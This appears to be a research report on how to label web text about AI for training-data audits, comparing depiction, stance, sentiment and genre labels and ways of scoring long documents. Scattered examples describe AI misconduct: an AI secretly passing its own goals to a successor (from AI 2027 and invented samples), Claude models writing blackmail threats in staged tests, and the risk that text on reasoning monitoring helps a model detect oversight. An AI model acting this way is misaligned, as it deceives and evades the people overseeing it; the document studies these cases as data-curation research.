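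Tice and colleagues largely accept this point. They say their filtered model's training data contained few or no examples of AI behaviour in high-stakes situations, and that the model had probably not learned the considerations involved. Many of their positive documents, by contrast, describe the misaligned option and explain why the AI rejects it. They recommend adding such documents rather than trying to remove all the bad ones. Also filtering the corpus improved results only marginally before post-training, and the difference largely disappeared afterwards.

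Another of their experiments partly tests the objection. They fine-tuned all four of their main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice. This kind of training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. If missing context made models more vulnerable, the filtered model should have done worst. All four became misaligned, and none consistently did better than the others. But bad advice about sport has little to do with AI, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the filtered model learned to cheat on its own tests.

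Tice and colleagues suggest adding positive documents, giving natural text about misalignment more context, and removing only especially harmful material. The codebook could help with the second step by finding pages where an AI misbehaves and the author expresses no view. It would help less with the third. Their example of text that might be worth removing is detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, because a model could use it to work out when it is being monitored. A technical manual on that subject might not show any AI misbehaving, so the codebook would label it neutral.

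## Stance, sentiment and depiction told apart

The depiction codebook records what the AI on a page does. Much of the existing research on text about AI instead measures what the author thinks of AI or how the author sounds.

Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text, whatever the text is about. Stance is the author's position for or against a named target, such as a product, a group of people or a law. A program can measure sentiment from the text alone, but to measure stance it also needs the target:

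sentiment = g(text)

stance = f(text, target)

*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) defines stance this way and allows three answers: favour, against and neutral. The invented examples below show that neither stance nor sentiment determines the other or the depiction label.

| Text | Depiction | Sentiment | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What a treat! The ship's computer picks off the crew one by one, and I grinned all the way through." | Misaligned, threatening | Positive | For the film |
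| "Models already lie to their testers. If Parliament doesn't license the companies now, people will die." | Misaligned, threatening | Negative | For AI licensing |
| "I'm sick of these snobs. The image generator drew exactly what I asked for, and it's art." | Aligned | Negative | For AI art |
| "Our choir has never sung a word written by a chatbot, and I love that about us." | Neutral | Positive | Against AI songwriting |
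| "The hospital's AI marked 41 scans for a second look, as instructed." | Aligned | Neutral | None |

A filter that removed negative text would delete the defence of AI art, in which the image generator follows instructions, and keep the film review, in which the ship's computer kills people.

The codebook's question about whether the author approves of the AI's conduct is a narrow stance label. Its target is what the AI does on the page being labelled, so the answer can differ from the author's opinion of AI in general.

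### One post, five targets

Here is another invented post:

> The new chatbot fixed my bibliography in a minute. The firm behind it took my friends' drawings without asking, and the law should make it pay them. I don't blame the people who use it.

| Target | Stance |
|---|---|
| This chatbot | For |
| The firm behind it | Against |
| People who use it | For, or none |
| A law making AI firms pay artists | For |
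| AI in general | Unclear |

If a researcher asks only for the author's "stance toward AI", one labeller may think of the chatbot and answer "for", while another thinks of the firm and answers "against". Both have read the post correctly, but they disagree because the question doesn't specify a target.

The stance label also depends on how the target is worded. If the researcher replaces the law with "free use of online art to train AI", the label changes from "for" to "against", though the author's opinion is the same. People can also oppose an AI bill for being too strict or too weak, so a count of opponents would group an industry lobbyist with a campaigner who wants AI banned.

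Writers often reveal a stance on a target by discussing something else, and even specialists can get the direction of that stance wrong. In *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two example messages about the 2016 US election, "I am sad that Hillary lost" and "I am happy that Trump won" (both shortened here), as favourable to Hillary Clinton. The second would normally count as unfavourable to her.

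A stance is a public statement, and it can differ from the attitude a person holds privately. For example, a marketing page can praise a chatbot that its writer dislikes. The difference matters to a pollster but probably not to someone studying training text, because the model is trained only on the page's text.

### What a 2016 competition showed about sentiment

The standard evidence that sentiment doesn't determine stance comes from SemEval, a series of competitions in automatic language analysis. In Task 6 of the 2016 competition, 19 teams tried to detect stance in tweets. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) describes the data, which consisted of 4,163 tweets, each paired with one of five targets: atheism, the claim that climate change is a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion.

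They found the tweets by searching for hashtags such as #GOHILLARY, then removed those hashtags so that programs couldn't rely on them. At least eight people judged the stance of each tweet. In a separate round a few months later, at least five people judged whether each tweet's language was positive or negative, without seeing the target.

Mohammad and colleagues used both sets of labels to test how well stance could be predicted from perfect knowledge of sentiment. For each target, they labelled positive tweets "favour" and negative ones "against", or the reverse, whichever scored better. Each score below is the average of the F1 scores for "favour" and "against", out of 100.

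| Method | All tweets pooled | Average over targets |
|---|---|---|
| Guess each target's commonest stance | 65.2 | 40.1 |
| Convert perfect sentiment labels | 57.2 | 53.1 |
| Winning team | 67.8 | 56.0 |
| Simple classifier using word and letter sequences | 69.0 | 58.0 |
| The same classifier plus lists of positive and negative words | 66.8 | 56.4 |

When the tweets were pooled, perfect sentiment labels predicted stance less well than guessing did. Pooling favors guessing because most tweets about four of the targets opposed them, while most about the fifth supported it. When scores were averaged over targets, sentiment did clearly better than guessing but still worse than a simple classifier that had learned the vocabulary of each debate.

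The tweets about atheism show why no fixed rule can convert tone to stance. About 60% of the training tweets for that target used positive language, yet about 59% opposed atheism, presumably because many praised God. Similarly, the choir that loves singing without chatbots uses positive language to oppose AI songwriting.

*Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (2019) concludes from earlier work that sentiment helps to predict stance when combined with other features. In the paper's own experiments, however, adding sentiment word lists lowered both scores.

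Stance was hardest to classify in tweets that expressed an opinion about something other than the target. These made up 26.5% of the tweets against a target, but only 5.1% of those in favour. The simple classifier, with an added check for the target's name, scored 75.0 on tweets that expressed an opinion about the target but only 43.0 on these, where guessing scored 41.3. It would probably have mislabelled a post that praises pencil drawing in a thread about image generators.

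Mohammad and colleagues distinguished tweets with a neutral stance, such as one giving Clinton "some strengths and some weaknesses", from tweets that gave no clue to stance, but merged the two groups because fewer than 1% of tweets were neutral. Balanced text may well be more common in web pages about AI, where merging the groups would put balanced essays together with installation manuals.

Second, a tweet that only repeated someone else's stance, for instance in a news story, counted as having that stance. Li and colleagues instruct their models to label text that only reports information as neutral. A news report quoting a critic of AI could therefore be labelled "against" in one study and "neutral" in the other.

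### Stance detection with current models

Language models' published scores on stance detection vary widely. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection*, a survey by Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), lists a macro-F1 score of 89.5 for GPT-4 on English tweets about climate change and 53.1 on tweets about vaccines in Basque and Spanish. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes equally. The two results come from different research groups, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap is due to language, topic or method. A second survey, *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* by Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), cites a study in which GPT-4 roughly matched people at classifying political stance but had trouble with sarcasm.

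In a more recent comparison, from September 2026, Li and colleagues tested models on 3,006 English text–target pairs and 2,584 Chinese conversations. For each conversation, the model had to label the stance of the last message. Only some of the English targets, and none of the Chinese ones, appeared in the training data. The figures are again macro-F1.

| Model | English texts | Chinese conversations |
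|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.1 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.5 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.0 | 56.9 |
| Jev | 77.9 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on each task | 79.9 | 60.9 |

Jev is a commercial model that picks from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. It nearly matched GPT-5.6 on the English texts. At the prices Li and colleagues paid, classifying a million similar texts would cost about $25 with Jev and $1,300 with GPT-5.6. The fine-tuned Qwen model, which is small and two years old, did best on the English texts. But Jev and Qwen both fell far behind on the Chinese conversations, so a cheap classifier's score on one kind of text is a poor guide to its score on another.

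The larger models may be more capable than the table suggests, because Li and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and sent GPT-5.6 up to 100 texts at a time.

GPT-5.6 made 655 mistakes on the Chinese conversations, but only 35 confused "favour" with "against". In the other 620, either the model or the human labellers had chosen "neutral". The model rarely mixed up the two sides, but its labels often differed from the human ones on whether a speaker had taken a side. Jev confused the two sides 373 times. On the English texts, however, "neutral" was GPT-5.6's best class.

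All five prompted models did better when the target was a noun phrase than when it was a full claim. GPT-5.6 scored 78.0 on noun phrases and 70.7 on claims. This suggests that "AI art" would be an easier target than "AI art is theft", though the claim is closer to what people argue about.

Pangtey and colleagues report that BERT and similar fine-tuned models often do worse when the target is new, but novelty isn't the only source of difficulty. In *StanceEval 2026* (2026), a competition on Arabic social media posts, the best score was 0.94 on two unfamiliar targets, electric cars and a three-term school year, but only 0.90 on women driving, a target related to the training topics. The organisers suggest that people may have written about women driving with more sarcasm and nuance, but they haven't confirmed this.

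It is still hard to test whether models understand sarcasm and other indirect expression, because a model can guess the right label for the wrong reason. *StanceFlip* (2026) tests whether models can forecast a change of stance in a conversation and identify what triggers it. On cases involving sarcasm or visual metaphor, GPT-4o scored 54.55% at forecasting the change and did much worse at identifying the trigger. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

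Web pages also don't come with a labelled target. In *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026), models had to find the targets themselves. They did this better when the text named a specific entity than when the target was an abstract idea, as about a fifth of the targets were. One small model found 96.63% of the abstract targets, but models tended to find these by listing several related phrases, which can lower precision. Someone comparing pages about AI would probably do better to choose a short list of targets in advance and ask the model about each one.

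### Reddit users on particular models

In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) studied how Reddit users reacted to new AI models. Their collection has 668,063 posts from 20 communities, written between October 2022 and December 2025. They report "sentiment", but define it as the poster's stance toward the AI system named in the post. To keep the target clear, they classified only posts that named a single model.

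The judge model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Its prompt required the label "neutral" unless the author explicitly expressed a view of the system or reported a good or bad experience with it. News of a release, requests for help, jokes and excitement about trying a model were neutral by default, so a post saying "Can't wait to try this!" has a positive tone but a neutral label.

The team checked the judge against the majority view of three people on 150 posts.

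| Label | Precision | Recall | Posts with this label according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 78% | 95% | 42 |
| Neutral | 94% | 74% | 82 |
| Positive | 65% | 85% | 26 |

These figures imply that the judge labelled about 51 posts negative, 65 neutral and 34 positive. Even with a prompt that favoured "neutral", it labelled more posts positive or negative than people did. About a third of its positive labels were wrong.

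In the full results, 38% of posts were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. The true neutral share may well be higher, but the 150 posts can't show by how much, because the team selected 50 from each class according to an earlier, simpler prompt, and they don't represent Reddit as a whole.

The changes after each release show that it would be misleading to read these labels as opinions of AI in general. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, the negative share of posts about DeepSeek rose by 16 percentage points. Much of the anger came from people who wanted to use R1 but met errors and downtime. After OpenAI released GPT-5, the negative share rose by 10.3 points, partly because users missed GPT-4o, the model it had replaced, which some described as a lost companion.

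Posts about Anthropic's models were also more often negative in communities devoted to those models (36.7%) than elsewhere (28.7%). Rahimzadeh and colleagues don't explain the difference, but regular users have more occasions to complain about a product.

### Whom the insults are aimed at

Zhang and colleagues measured hostility in their Reddit study of disputes about AI. Their codebook has two questions. The first is whether a post is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The second, for toxic posts only, is what the post mainly attacks:

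- AI systems, including their output and robots
- AI companies
- people who support or use AI
- people who oppose it
- platforms and institutions, such as schools, employers and regulators
- something else, or several of these

Under these rules, harsh criticism of AI is toxic only if it becomes insulting. Complaining that ChatGPT keeps failing at primary-school arithmetic is not toxic, but calling AI enthusiasts "disgusting ableists" is. Labellers also had to identify what each post attacked, not just what it mentioned.

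Three of the researchers labelled 766 posts, of which 112 (14.6%) were toxic. They tested eight language models and two much simpler methods against these labels. The table shows some of the results.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
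| MiniLM | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.25 |

One simple method uses the MiniLM encoder to give each post the label whose definition is most similar to it. Its precision was 0.15, about the same as flagging posts at random. GLM-4-32B labelled 89% of posts correctly but missed most of the toxic ones. GPT-5-mini caught nearly all the toxic posts, but half the posts it flagged were not toxic, so it would suit the first stage of a filter better than a final count.

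GPT-5.4-mini, the detector Zhang and colleagues chose, labelled 30.0% of posts toxic in communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, compared with 4.4% in general AI communities. Detector errors don't explain the gap. People labelling samples by hand found 27.5% and 1.8% of posts toxic, a larger relative gap, although the second figure rests on only seven toxic posts.

Toxicity is not a reliable sign of opposition to AI. In communities that support AI, 35.6% of posts were toxic, and 67.2% of those attacked people who oppose AI. In communities that oppose AI, 29.1% of posts were toxic, and the most common target was people who support it (46.5%). AI systems and companies were the main target only in the general communities, where 67.5% of toxic posts attacked them. The difference between 35.6% and 29.1% isn't statistically significant when each community counts once, and one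 community supplied 94.3% of the pro-AI posts.

Most of the detector's mistakes were on posts near the line between criticism and abuse. Of the 24 toxic posts it missed, ten used sarcasm or mild derision and nine expressed contempt for AI-generated content, often with the word "slop". Of the 32 posts it wrongly flagged, 13 criticised AI products or companies in strong language. The detector and the human labellers both marked 88 posts as toxic. They disagreed about the target of 30 of these, but the detector mixed up supporters and opponents of AI in only five.

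### Choosing a measure

Stance is the right measure for tracking public opinion, and it should be reported separately for each target. A survey of web pages could cover chatbots, AI companies and a particular law, and might find support for chatbots but anger at AI companies. It should also report how many pages took no position, since the Reddit results suggest that judge models can label text as expressing an opinion when people see none.

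The right label for a filter depends on what the filter is meant to remove. A toxicity label suits a developer who wants less abuse in the training text, but it would miss a politely written story about an AI that poisons its owner. Filtering out pages with a stance against AI would be worse at removing depictions of harmful AI, because it would delete sober criticism of AI companies and keep killer-robot stories by writers who favour AI.

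An audit of what a model might learn about AI characters needs depiction labels, because Tice and colleagues' pretraining experiments varied what AIs did in the documents, not what the writers thought of AI. Stance toward people may also be worth recording. Kumar and colleagues found that a model trained on documents about exploitative chatbot users became suspicious of harmless requests. Posts that call AI users thieves or frauds, most of which the depiction codebook would label neutral, might have a similar effect, though nobody has tested this.

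## Telling fiction, speculation and factual reporting apart

Under the depiction codebook, an AI's conduct counts in the same way whether it happened, might happen or never will, and labellers record fiction separately. A single "fiction" box is too crude for that. A lab's report of a staged test, a forecast written as a story and a joke news item all contain something made up, but they make different claims about real AI systems. Labellers can separate them with three questions:

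- Did someone invent the AI's conduct?
- Does the text claim that the conduct has happened?
- Does the text predict that AI will act this way?

The labels fiction, speculation and factual reporting apply to what the AI does, not to the page as a whole. Otherwise a review of a film about AI would be labelled factual because the film exists.

| Text | Invented? | Claimed to have happened? | Predicted? |
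|---|---|---|---|
| Short story about a robot that poisons its owner | Yes | No | No |
| Review of a film about the same robot | Yes | No | No |
| *AI 2027* | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thought experiment about an AI told to make paperclips | Yes | No | Depends on the author |
| Lab's report of a staged test | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Satirical news item | Yes | Only as a joke | No |
| Role-play log | Partly | Unclear | No |

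The first two questions need separate answers because a document can be invented and also claim to be true, as with a hoax about a chatbot that had its owner arrested.

*AI 2027*, a forecast scenario that AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes increasingly capable models at an imaginary company. In one passage, "Agent-4 proceeds as before, but more cautiously this time" while working out how to make its successor loyal to itself. The passage is in the present tense and contains neither "will" nor a date, so a reader who saw it alone would probably take it for science fiction. The paperclip story can be just as vivid without being a forecast, because its author may only want to show that a harmless-sounding goal can have terrible results.

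Reports of staged tests describe real AI behaviour in an invented setting. In Anthropic's tests, for example, Claude models wrote blackmail threats to fictional engineers. Labelling the report as fiction would discard evidence about real models, while ignoring the staging would suggest that Claude had threatened a real person.

Role-play logs are harder to label. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a space station's evil computer, and the chatbot threatens to let the air out. The chatbot did produce the threat, but in character and at the user's request. If the user posts only the threat, the page looks like a report of a chatbot threatening someone unprompted, and a careful labeller can only answer "unclear".

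Labellers can usually tell from the page what a text claims or predicts. They may need outside knowledge to tell whether the events it describes were invented, since a hoax and a true report can have exactly the same wording. If a judge model labels this from the text alone, its label may reflect only how plausible the events sound.

### Sorting web pages by genre

Researchers have done much more work on sorting web pages by genre, or kind of text. Many linguists prefer the term "register", meaning a variety of language used in a particular situation, such as reporting news or giving instructions.

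The Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE) contains 48,452 pages found in late 2012 by searching Google for common three-word phrases. Laippala, Rönnqvist and colleagues (2022) released it in full with *Register identification from the unrestricted open Web*. Four crowdworkers labelled each page using eight main registers and 47 subregisters that the project had worked out from the pages.

| Main register | Some of its subregisters |
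|---|---|
| Narrative | News report, personal blog, magazine article, short story |
| Opinion | Review, opinion blog, letter to the editor |
| Informational description | Encyclopedia article, research article, course materials |
| Informational persuasion | Description with intent to sell, editorial |
| How-to | Recipe, technical support |
| Interactive discussion | Discussion forum, question-and-answer forum |
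| Spoken | Interview, formal speech, TV or film script |
| Lyrical | Poem, song lyrics, prayer |

A short story and a news report share the main register "narrative" because both recount events, so the label doesn't show whether the events happened. The scheme also has no label for a conversation with a chatbot, which is unsurprising for pages collected in 2012.

In *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning* (2024), Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues at the University of Turku trained classifiers on a simplified version of the scheme. This version has 25 labels: the eight main registers, a ninth for machine-translated text, and 16 subregisters. Short stories, poems and film scripts no longer have their own labels, so a short story would get only the label "narrative", as would a magazine article.

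*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a large web corpus labelled with the Turku classifier. The corpus includes the classifier's certainty as well as the label, so users can set their own threshold, but no threshold will separate short stories from other narratives.

X-GENRE merges three earlier collections, including CORE, into nine labels: information/explanation, news, instruction, opinion/argumentation, forum, prose/lyrical, legal, promotion and other. Henriksson and colleagues point out that "prose/lyrical", the obvious label for stories, also includes CORE's leftover narratives, whose language is closer to informational description.

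Wettig and colleagues created 24 format labels for their WebOrganizer tool, including "creative writing", defined as a short story, chapters from a novel, a poem or song lyrics. Apart from CORE's original "short story", this is the closest label in the four schemes to a fiction label for whole pages.

| Scheme | Number of labels | Label for a short story | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 8 main, 47 narrower | Short story | 68% F1 |
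| Turku classifier | 9 main, 16 narrower | Narrative | 77% F1 |
| X-GENRE | 9 | Prose/lyrical | 80% F1 |
| WebOrganizer formats | 24 | Creative writing | 91.8% accuracy |

The scores don't show which scheme is best. The first three compare classifiers with human labels, but on different collections. The last compares a student model with its judge model, and only on pages where the judge was confident. When Henriksson and colleagues converted their own labels to X-GENRE's shorter list, the score barely changed, so having fewer labels did not make the task easier.

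### Pages of more than one kind

People often disagree about genre too. At least three of the four crowdworkers agreed on only 69% of CORE's pages. Trained experts did better when two of them labelled the same pages with the CORE scheme, with agreement of 80% in Finnish, 78% in French and 84% in Swedish. Experts labelling a Slovenian collection with a different scheme reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

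The Turku classifier scored 79%, 75% and 81% in the same three languages, so it matched the experts' labels nearly as well as the experts matched each other's. Larger models and longer inputs brought almost no improvement.

To find out why, Henriksson and colleagues used a tool that flags a page when a classifier's prediction differs strongly from the human label. It flagged 24% of the pages. On the unflagged pages, F1 rose to 89%, or 91% for a classifier trained only on unflagged pages. The team concludes that ambiguous pages, not weak models, limit performance. That is plausible, but part of the rise is automatic, because the tool removes pages on which a similar classifier disagreed with people. Training only on unflagged pages also lowered F1 on the full collection from 77% to 59%.

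Many pages belong to more than one genre. If two of CORE's crowdworkers chose "narrative" and the other two chose "opinion", the page received both labels and counted as a hybrid. Narrative combined most often with opinion and with informational description. Henriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 25% of web pages are hybrids.

*CLASSLA-web* (2024), which describes seven South Slavic web corpora labelled with X-GENRE, reports a much lower figure. The classifier labelled a page "mix" when no genre reached a probability of 0.8, which happened on only 3% to 5% of pages. A manual check found that this threshold identified mixed pages well. The two figures measure different things, though, because a classifier can give one genre a high probability even when human readers disagree about the page.

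A blogger might retell a film in which a computer murders a crew, then argue that governments should license AI companies. WebOrganizer's judge assigns only the most prominent format, which leaves out either the story or the argument. A single "mix" class for all hybrids doesn't show either one, and when Henriksson and colleagues tried it, F1 fell from 77% to 72%. Allowing two labels records that the page contains both, but not which part the AI appears in.

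### Fictional AIs outside fiction

A good fiction label would still miss many pages about fictional AIs, because people also describe them in encyclopedias, fan wikis, reviews and forums. Nobody seems to have counted these pages, but Wettig and colleagues' figures show how common the relevant formats are across all subjects. The last column gives each format's share after FineWeb's educational filter.

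| Page about a fictional AI | Likely format | Share of corpus | Share after filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story itself | Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Plot summary or fan wiki entry | Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% |
| Critic's essay | Nonfiction writing | 6.6% | 13.7% |
| Fans arguing about the ending | Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Viewer's review | User review | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The filter makes creative writing rarer and more than quadruples the share of knowledge articles. Most pages in these formats have nothing to do with AI or fiction, but training data filtered this way might still contain a smaller share of stories about murderous computers and a larger share of encyclopedia entries summarising them.

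Another possible approach is to look for fiction by its language. The philosopher John Searle and the linguist Ann Banfield both tried to explain what makes fiction a distinct kind of discourse, Searle by looking at the author's strategies and Banfield by looking at grammatical "signposts".

In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) studied how novels in the training data affect a language model. They trained two copies of BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained one on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels, mostly in popular genres such as romance and fantasy.

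On Wikipedia articles that neither copy had seen, the Wikipedia-only model guessed 65% of hidden words and the model with novels 63%. Yet the second model was consistently better at a couple of dozen words, even in these articles. They included:

- personal pronouns, such as "you", "she" and "them"
- words for speech, such as "say" and "asks"
- words for thoughts and wishes, such as "know" and "want"
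- words for possibilities, such as "could" and "would"

Names didn't follow this pattern, even though the literary scholar Catherine Gallagher had treated the named character as central to the novel. The words on which exposure to novels hurt the model's performance most included "michelle" and "ronnie".

Roland and So also had each model generate sentences. The Wikipedia-only model produced sentences about elections, chart positions and how many eggs a bird lays. About half the sentences from the model trained on novels contained dialogue, and another quarter described characters' thoughts or actions.

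These cues can probably pick out a typical chapter of a novel, but they fail on writing about fiction. This invented entry comes from a fan wiki for a video game:

> MOTHER-9 was commissioned in 2291 to run the Ceres mines. During the strike of 2304 it sealed the lower levels, killing 212 miners. Its core is now in the Vesta museum.

The entry gives dates, place names and a death toll, but it has no dialogue and doesn't describe what anyone wants. Apart from the years, it reads like an encyclopedia article about an industrial accident. A plot summary has the same problem, and a review may use "I" and "you" but still give no sign that the robot is imaginary. Dialogue and descriptions of people's thoughts don't reliably indicate fiction either, because a true account of a factory accident may be full of both.

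Searching for similar texts doesn't reliably separate fiction, speculation and factual reporting. Wettig and colleagues grouped pages automatically using an encoder's output, then measured how closely the groups matched the pages' topic and format labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was about 0.46 for topics but only 0.13 for formats. If pages about robots follow the same pattern, a search that starts from a news report about a robot will tend to find fiction about robots as well.

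A page's source can be more informative. When Wettig and colleagues hid the web address from their format classifier, its accuracy fell from 91.8% to 88.9%. For satire, the address may be the only clue. The headline "Smart fridge demands back pay from family of four" is a joke on a humour site, but could pass for odd news on a copied page with no site name.

### What novels give a model

The BERT experiment is also relevant to what a model might learn from stories about AI. When Roland and So tested both models on unseen novels, the one trained on novels correctly predicted 66% of hidden words, against 54% for the other. They then selected the passages where the novel-trained model had gained most, taking one from each of up to fifty authors. Every passage had more than one character, and most came from a turning point in the plot.

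In one example, a woman in hospital sees a man clench his jaw and infers that he wants to argue. Roland and So conclude that novels mainly teach a model to produce plausible people who have intentions and react to the intentions of others. If so, stories might help a model play any character with a will of its own, including an AI that doesn't appear in any of those stories.

That last step is untested. BERT fills in blanks and is not a chatbot, and Roland and So didn't examine AI characters or the model's own behavior. They also compared novels only with Wikipedia, which contains unusually little conversation. Forums and blogs are full of people saying what they want, so a model trained on a broad web crawl might learn much of this without novels.

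### The same conduct in different genres

The synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues used in pretraining show why genre and depiction need separate labels. Claude Opus 4.5 turned the passage about Agent-4 into one of their test questions, in which an AI designing its successor chooses whether to make the new model loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

The documents written for such questions included research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science-fiction passages and film plot summaries. These invented examples show how the successor scenario could look in four of those forms.

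| Form | Example | Claims it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | "In 14 of 200 runs, the model gave its successor its own goals and hid the change." | Yes |
| News article | "An AI system secretly passed its own goals to its replacement, the company said on Monday." | Yes |
| Lecture transcript | "Now suppose the model is building the next one. It could hide its own goals in there." | No |
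| Film plot summary | "Told to build her replacement, Iris hides her own goals in its code." | No |

The depiction label is "misaligned" in every row. A genre classifier would put the examples in four categories, and a filter for fiction might catch only the last. All four examples are invented, including the paper and the news article, so a text in a factual genre can still describe events that never happened.

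In Tice and colleagues' collection, aligned and misaligned versions came in the same range of forms, so a classifier couldn't learn much about the AI's conduct from the genre. The web is probably less balanced, with misaligned AIs appearing more often in thrillers than in product manuals. A student classifier trained on web pages could learn to treat dialogue and suspense as signs of misalignment, and then mislabel a tense story in which the AI saves everyone. Researchers can check for this by measuring accuracy within each genre, using stories about well-behaved AIs and news reports about badly behaved ones.

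### Whether fiction should count the same

One argument for counting fiction and reporting equally is that a language model trains on both in the same way. A model trained on a fictional story in which a ship's computer lies to the crew still learns to predict those lies.

The argument for discounting fiction is that a model can learn which genre a behaviour appears in as well as the behaviour itself. It may correctly learn that computers lie in thrillers without expecting an AI assistant to lie to a user.

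Researchers could settle much of this by training otherwise identical models on the same events, written as a news report for one model and as a story for the other. The two versions would need to match in length, stakes and the amount of text about the AI. The published evidence is less direct than such an experiment would be.

*Believe It or Not* provides evidence on whether framing a text as false or fictional keeps a model trained on it from believing its content. Notices that the claims were false did little to stop models from believing plausible ones. An instruction to pretend, which is closer to how fiction works, could prevent the belief, but only when the training text consisted of chats. This result may not apply to web pages, which are mostly documents.

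This suggests that printing "a novel" above a text might have little effect. However, the documents stated falsehoods in a factual style. A story has signs of being fiction throughout, so a model might be less likely to learn its contents as fact. A model could also correctly identify HAL 9000 as fictional and still behave like HAL when a prompt puts it in charge of a spaceship.

Tice and colleagues tried two collections of fiction. The collection of rewritten novels held 5,219 stories, and the other held 28,872 new stories about a virtuous character identified only by a special symbol. The team added each collection during midtraining to models whose training data had been filtered to remove AI-related text. Both collections worked much less well than the usual alignment documents.

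That looks like evidence for discounting fiction, but the collections differed in too many ways:

- The usual documents described the same kinds of high-stakes choices as the test, while the stories generally didn't.
- The rewritten stories averaged about 169,000 tokens and the new ones about 12,000, against roughly 740 for the usual documents. Much of that length went on plot and scenery instead of the AI's conduct.
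- The usual documents included science-fiction passages and film plots, so this was never a comparison of fiction with fact.

When the prompt told the model trained on the new stories that it was the character with the special symbol, it chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on unfiltered text. But filtering alone had already lowered that rate, so the stories may not have caused the reduction.

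In Anthropic's experiments, training on stories about an AI that follows its constitution made Claude models better behaved. Fiction can therefore influence a model's behavior, at least when developers write it for that purpose and add it late in training. It is still unknown how its effect compares with that of equally detailed factual reporting.

Forecasts complicate the choice further. The scenario in *AI 2027* is invented, like a thriller's plot, but it is about what real AI systems may soon do. A model that gives thrillers little weight could reasonably give such a forecast more.

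The choice can reverse the result of an audit. Suppose labellers find these made-up numbers of pages, where "fiction" covers all invented conduct that the text neither predicts nor claims to be real:

| | Reports | Forecasts | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 60 | 140 | 800 |
| Aligned AI | 450 | 50 | 100 |

Let *w* be the weight of a page of fiction compared with a report or forecast. The totals are then

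misaligned = 200 + 800*w*

aligned = 500 + 100*w*

If fiction counts fully (*w* = 1), misaligned AIs lead 1,000 to 600. If it doesn't count (*w* = 0), aligned AIs lead 500 to 200. The totals are equal when *w* is 3/7, or about 0.43. Since there is no good estimate of *w*, an audit should publish all six counts so that readers can apply their own weight and change it when better experiments appear.

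## Labelling passages or whole documents

The codebook for depictions of AI gives each page one set of labels. That works for a short news report, but a long page may mention AI only briefly. Imagine a 100-minute podcast about cycling. At 150 words a minute, the transcript has 15,000 words, or roughly 20,000 tokens. For two of those minutes, a host talks about a film:

> So this robot runs a lighthouse, and for an hour it's lovely. Then the keeper asks it to call her a boat. It tells her the radio's broken, but it isn't. By the end, she's been stuck up there nine years. Anyway, let's talk about tyres.

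A label for the whole transcript would have to be "misaligned and threatening". The codebook's exception for passing mentions doesn't apply, because the AI in this film is the only AI mentioned in the transcript. A filter using that label would remove 98 minutes of talk about cycling along with the two minutes about the robot.

Labelling by paragraph selects the passage about the film without the rest of the transcript. Labelling by sentence is finer still, but many sentences mean little on their own. "It tells her the radio's broken" could describe an honest robot, and "It isn't" doesn't mention a robot or a lie. A classifier that read one sentence at a time could therefore miss the deception.

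### Combining chunk scores

Many small classifiers can't read 20,000 tokens at once. Researchers therefore cut long documents into chunks, score each chunk separately and combine the scores.

Suppose a classifier reads 500 tokens at a time, so the podcast has 40 chunks. It gives a score of 0.95 to any chunk that seems to show a misaligned AI and 0.02 to the rest. The table compares the podcast with a thriller in which a robot schemes in 30 of 40 chunks, and with a cookbook in which the classifier wrongly gives 0.95 to a recipe for killer robot cupcakes.

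| Rule | Podcast | Thriller | Cookbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst chunk: flag if any chunk passes 0.5 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Majority: flag if most chunks pass 0.5 | Not flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Average of all scores | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Average of the top tenth of scores | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Share of chunks that pass 0.5 | 2.5% | 75% | 2.5% |

The podcast and the cookbook get the same result in every row because each has one high score and 39 low ones. No way of combining the scores can separate them, so a person or a judge model has to reread the high-scoring chunk.

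The web-corpus classifier in *CORTEX* (2026) uses two of these rules. It averages the scores of all chunks to judge a document's temporal relevance, but only those of the highest-scoring chunks to judge its quality. Its chunks are 512 tokens long and overlap by half, which helps when a passage crosses a chunk boundary.

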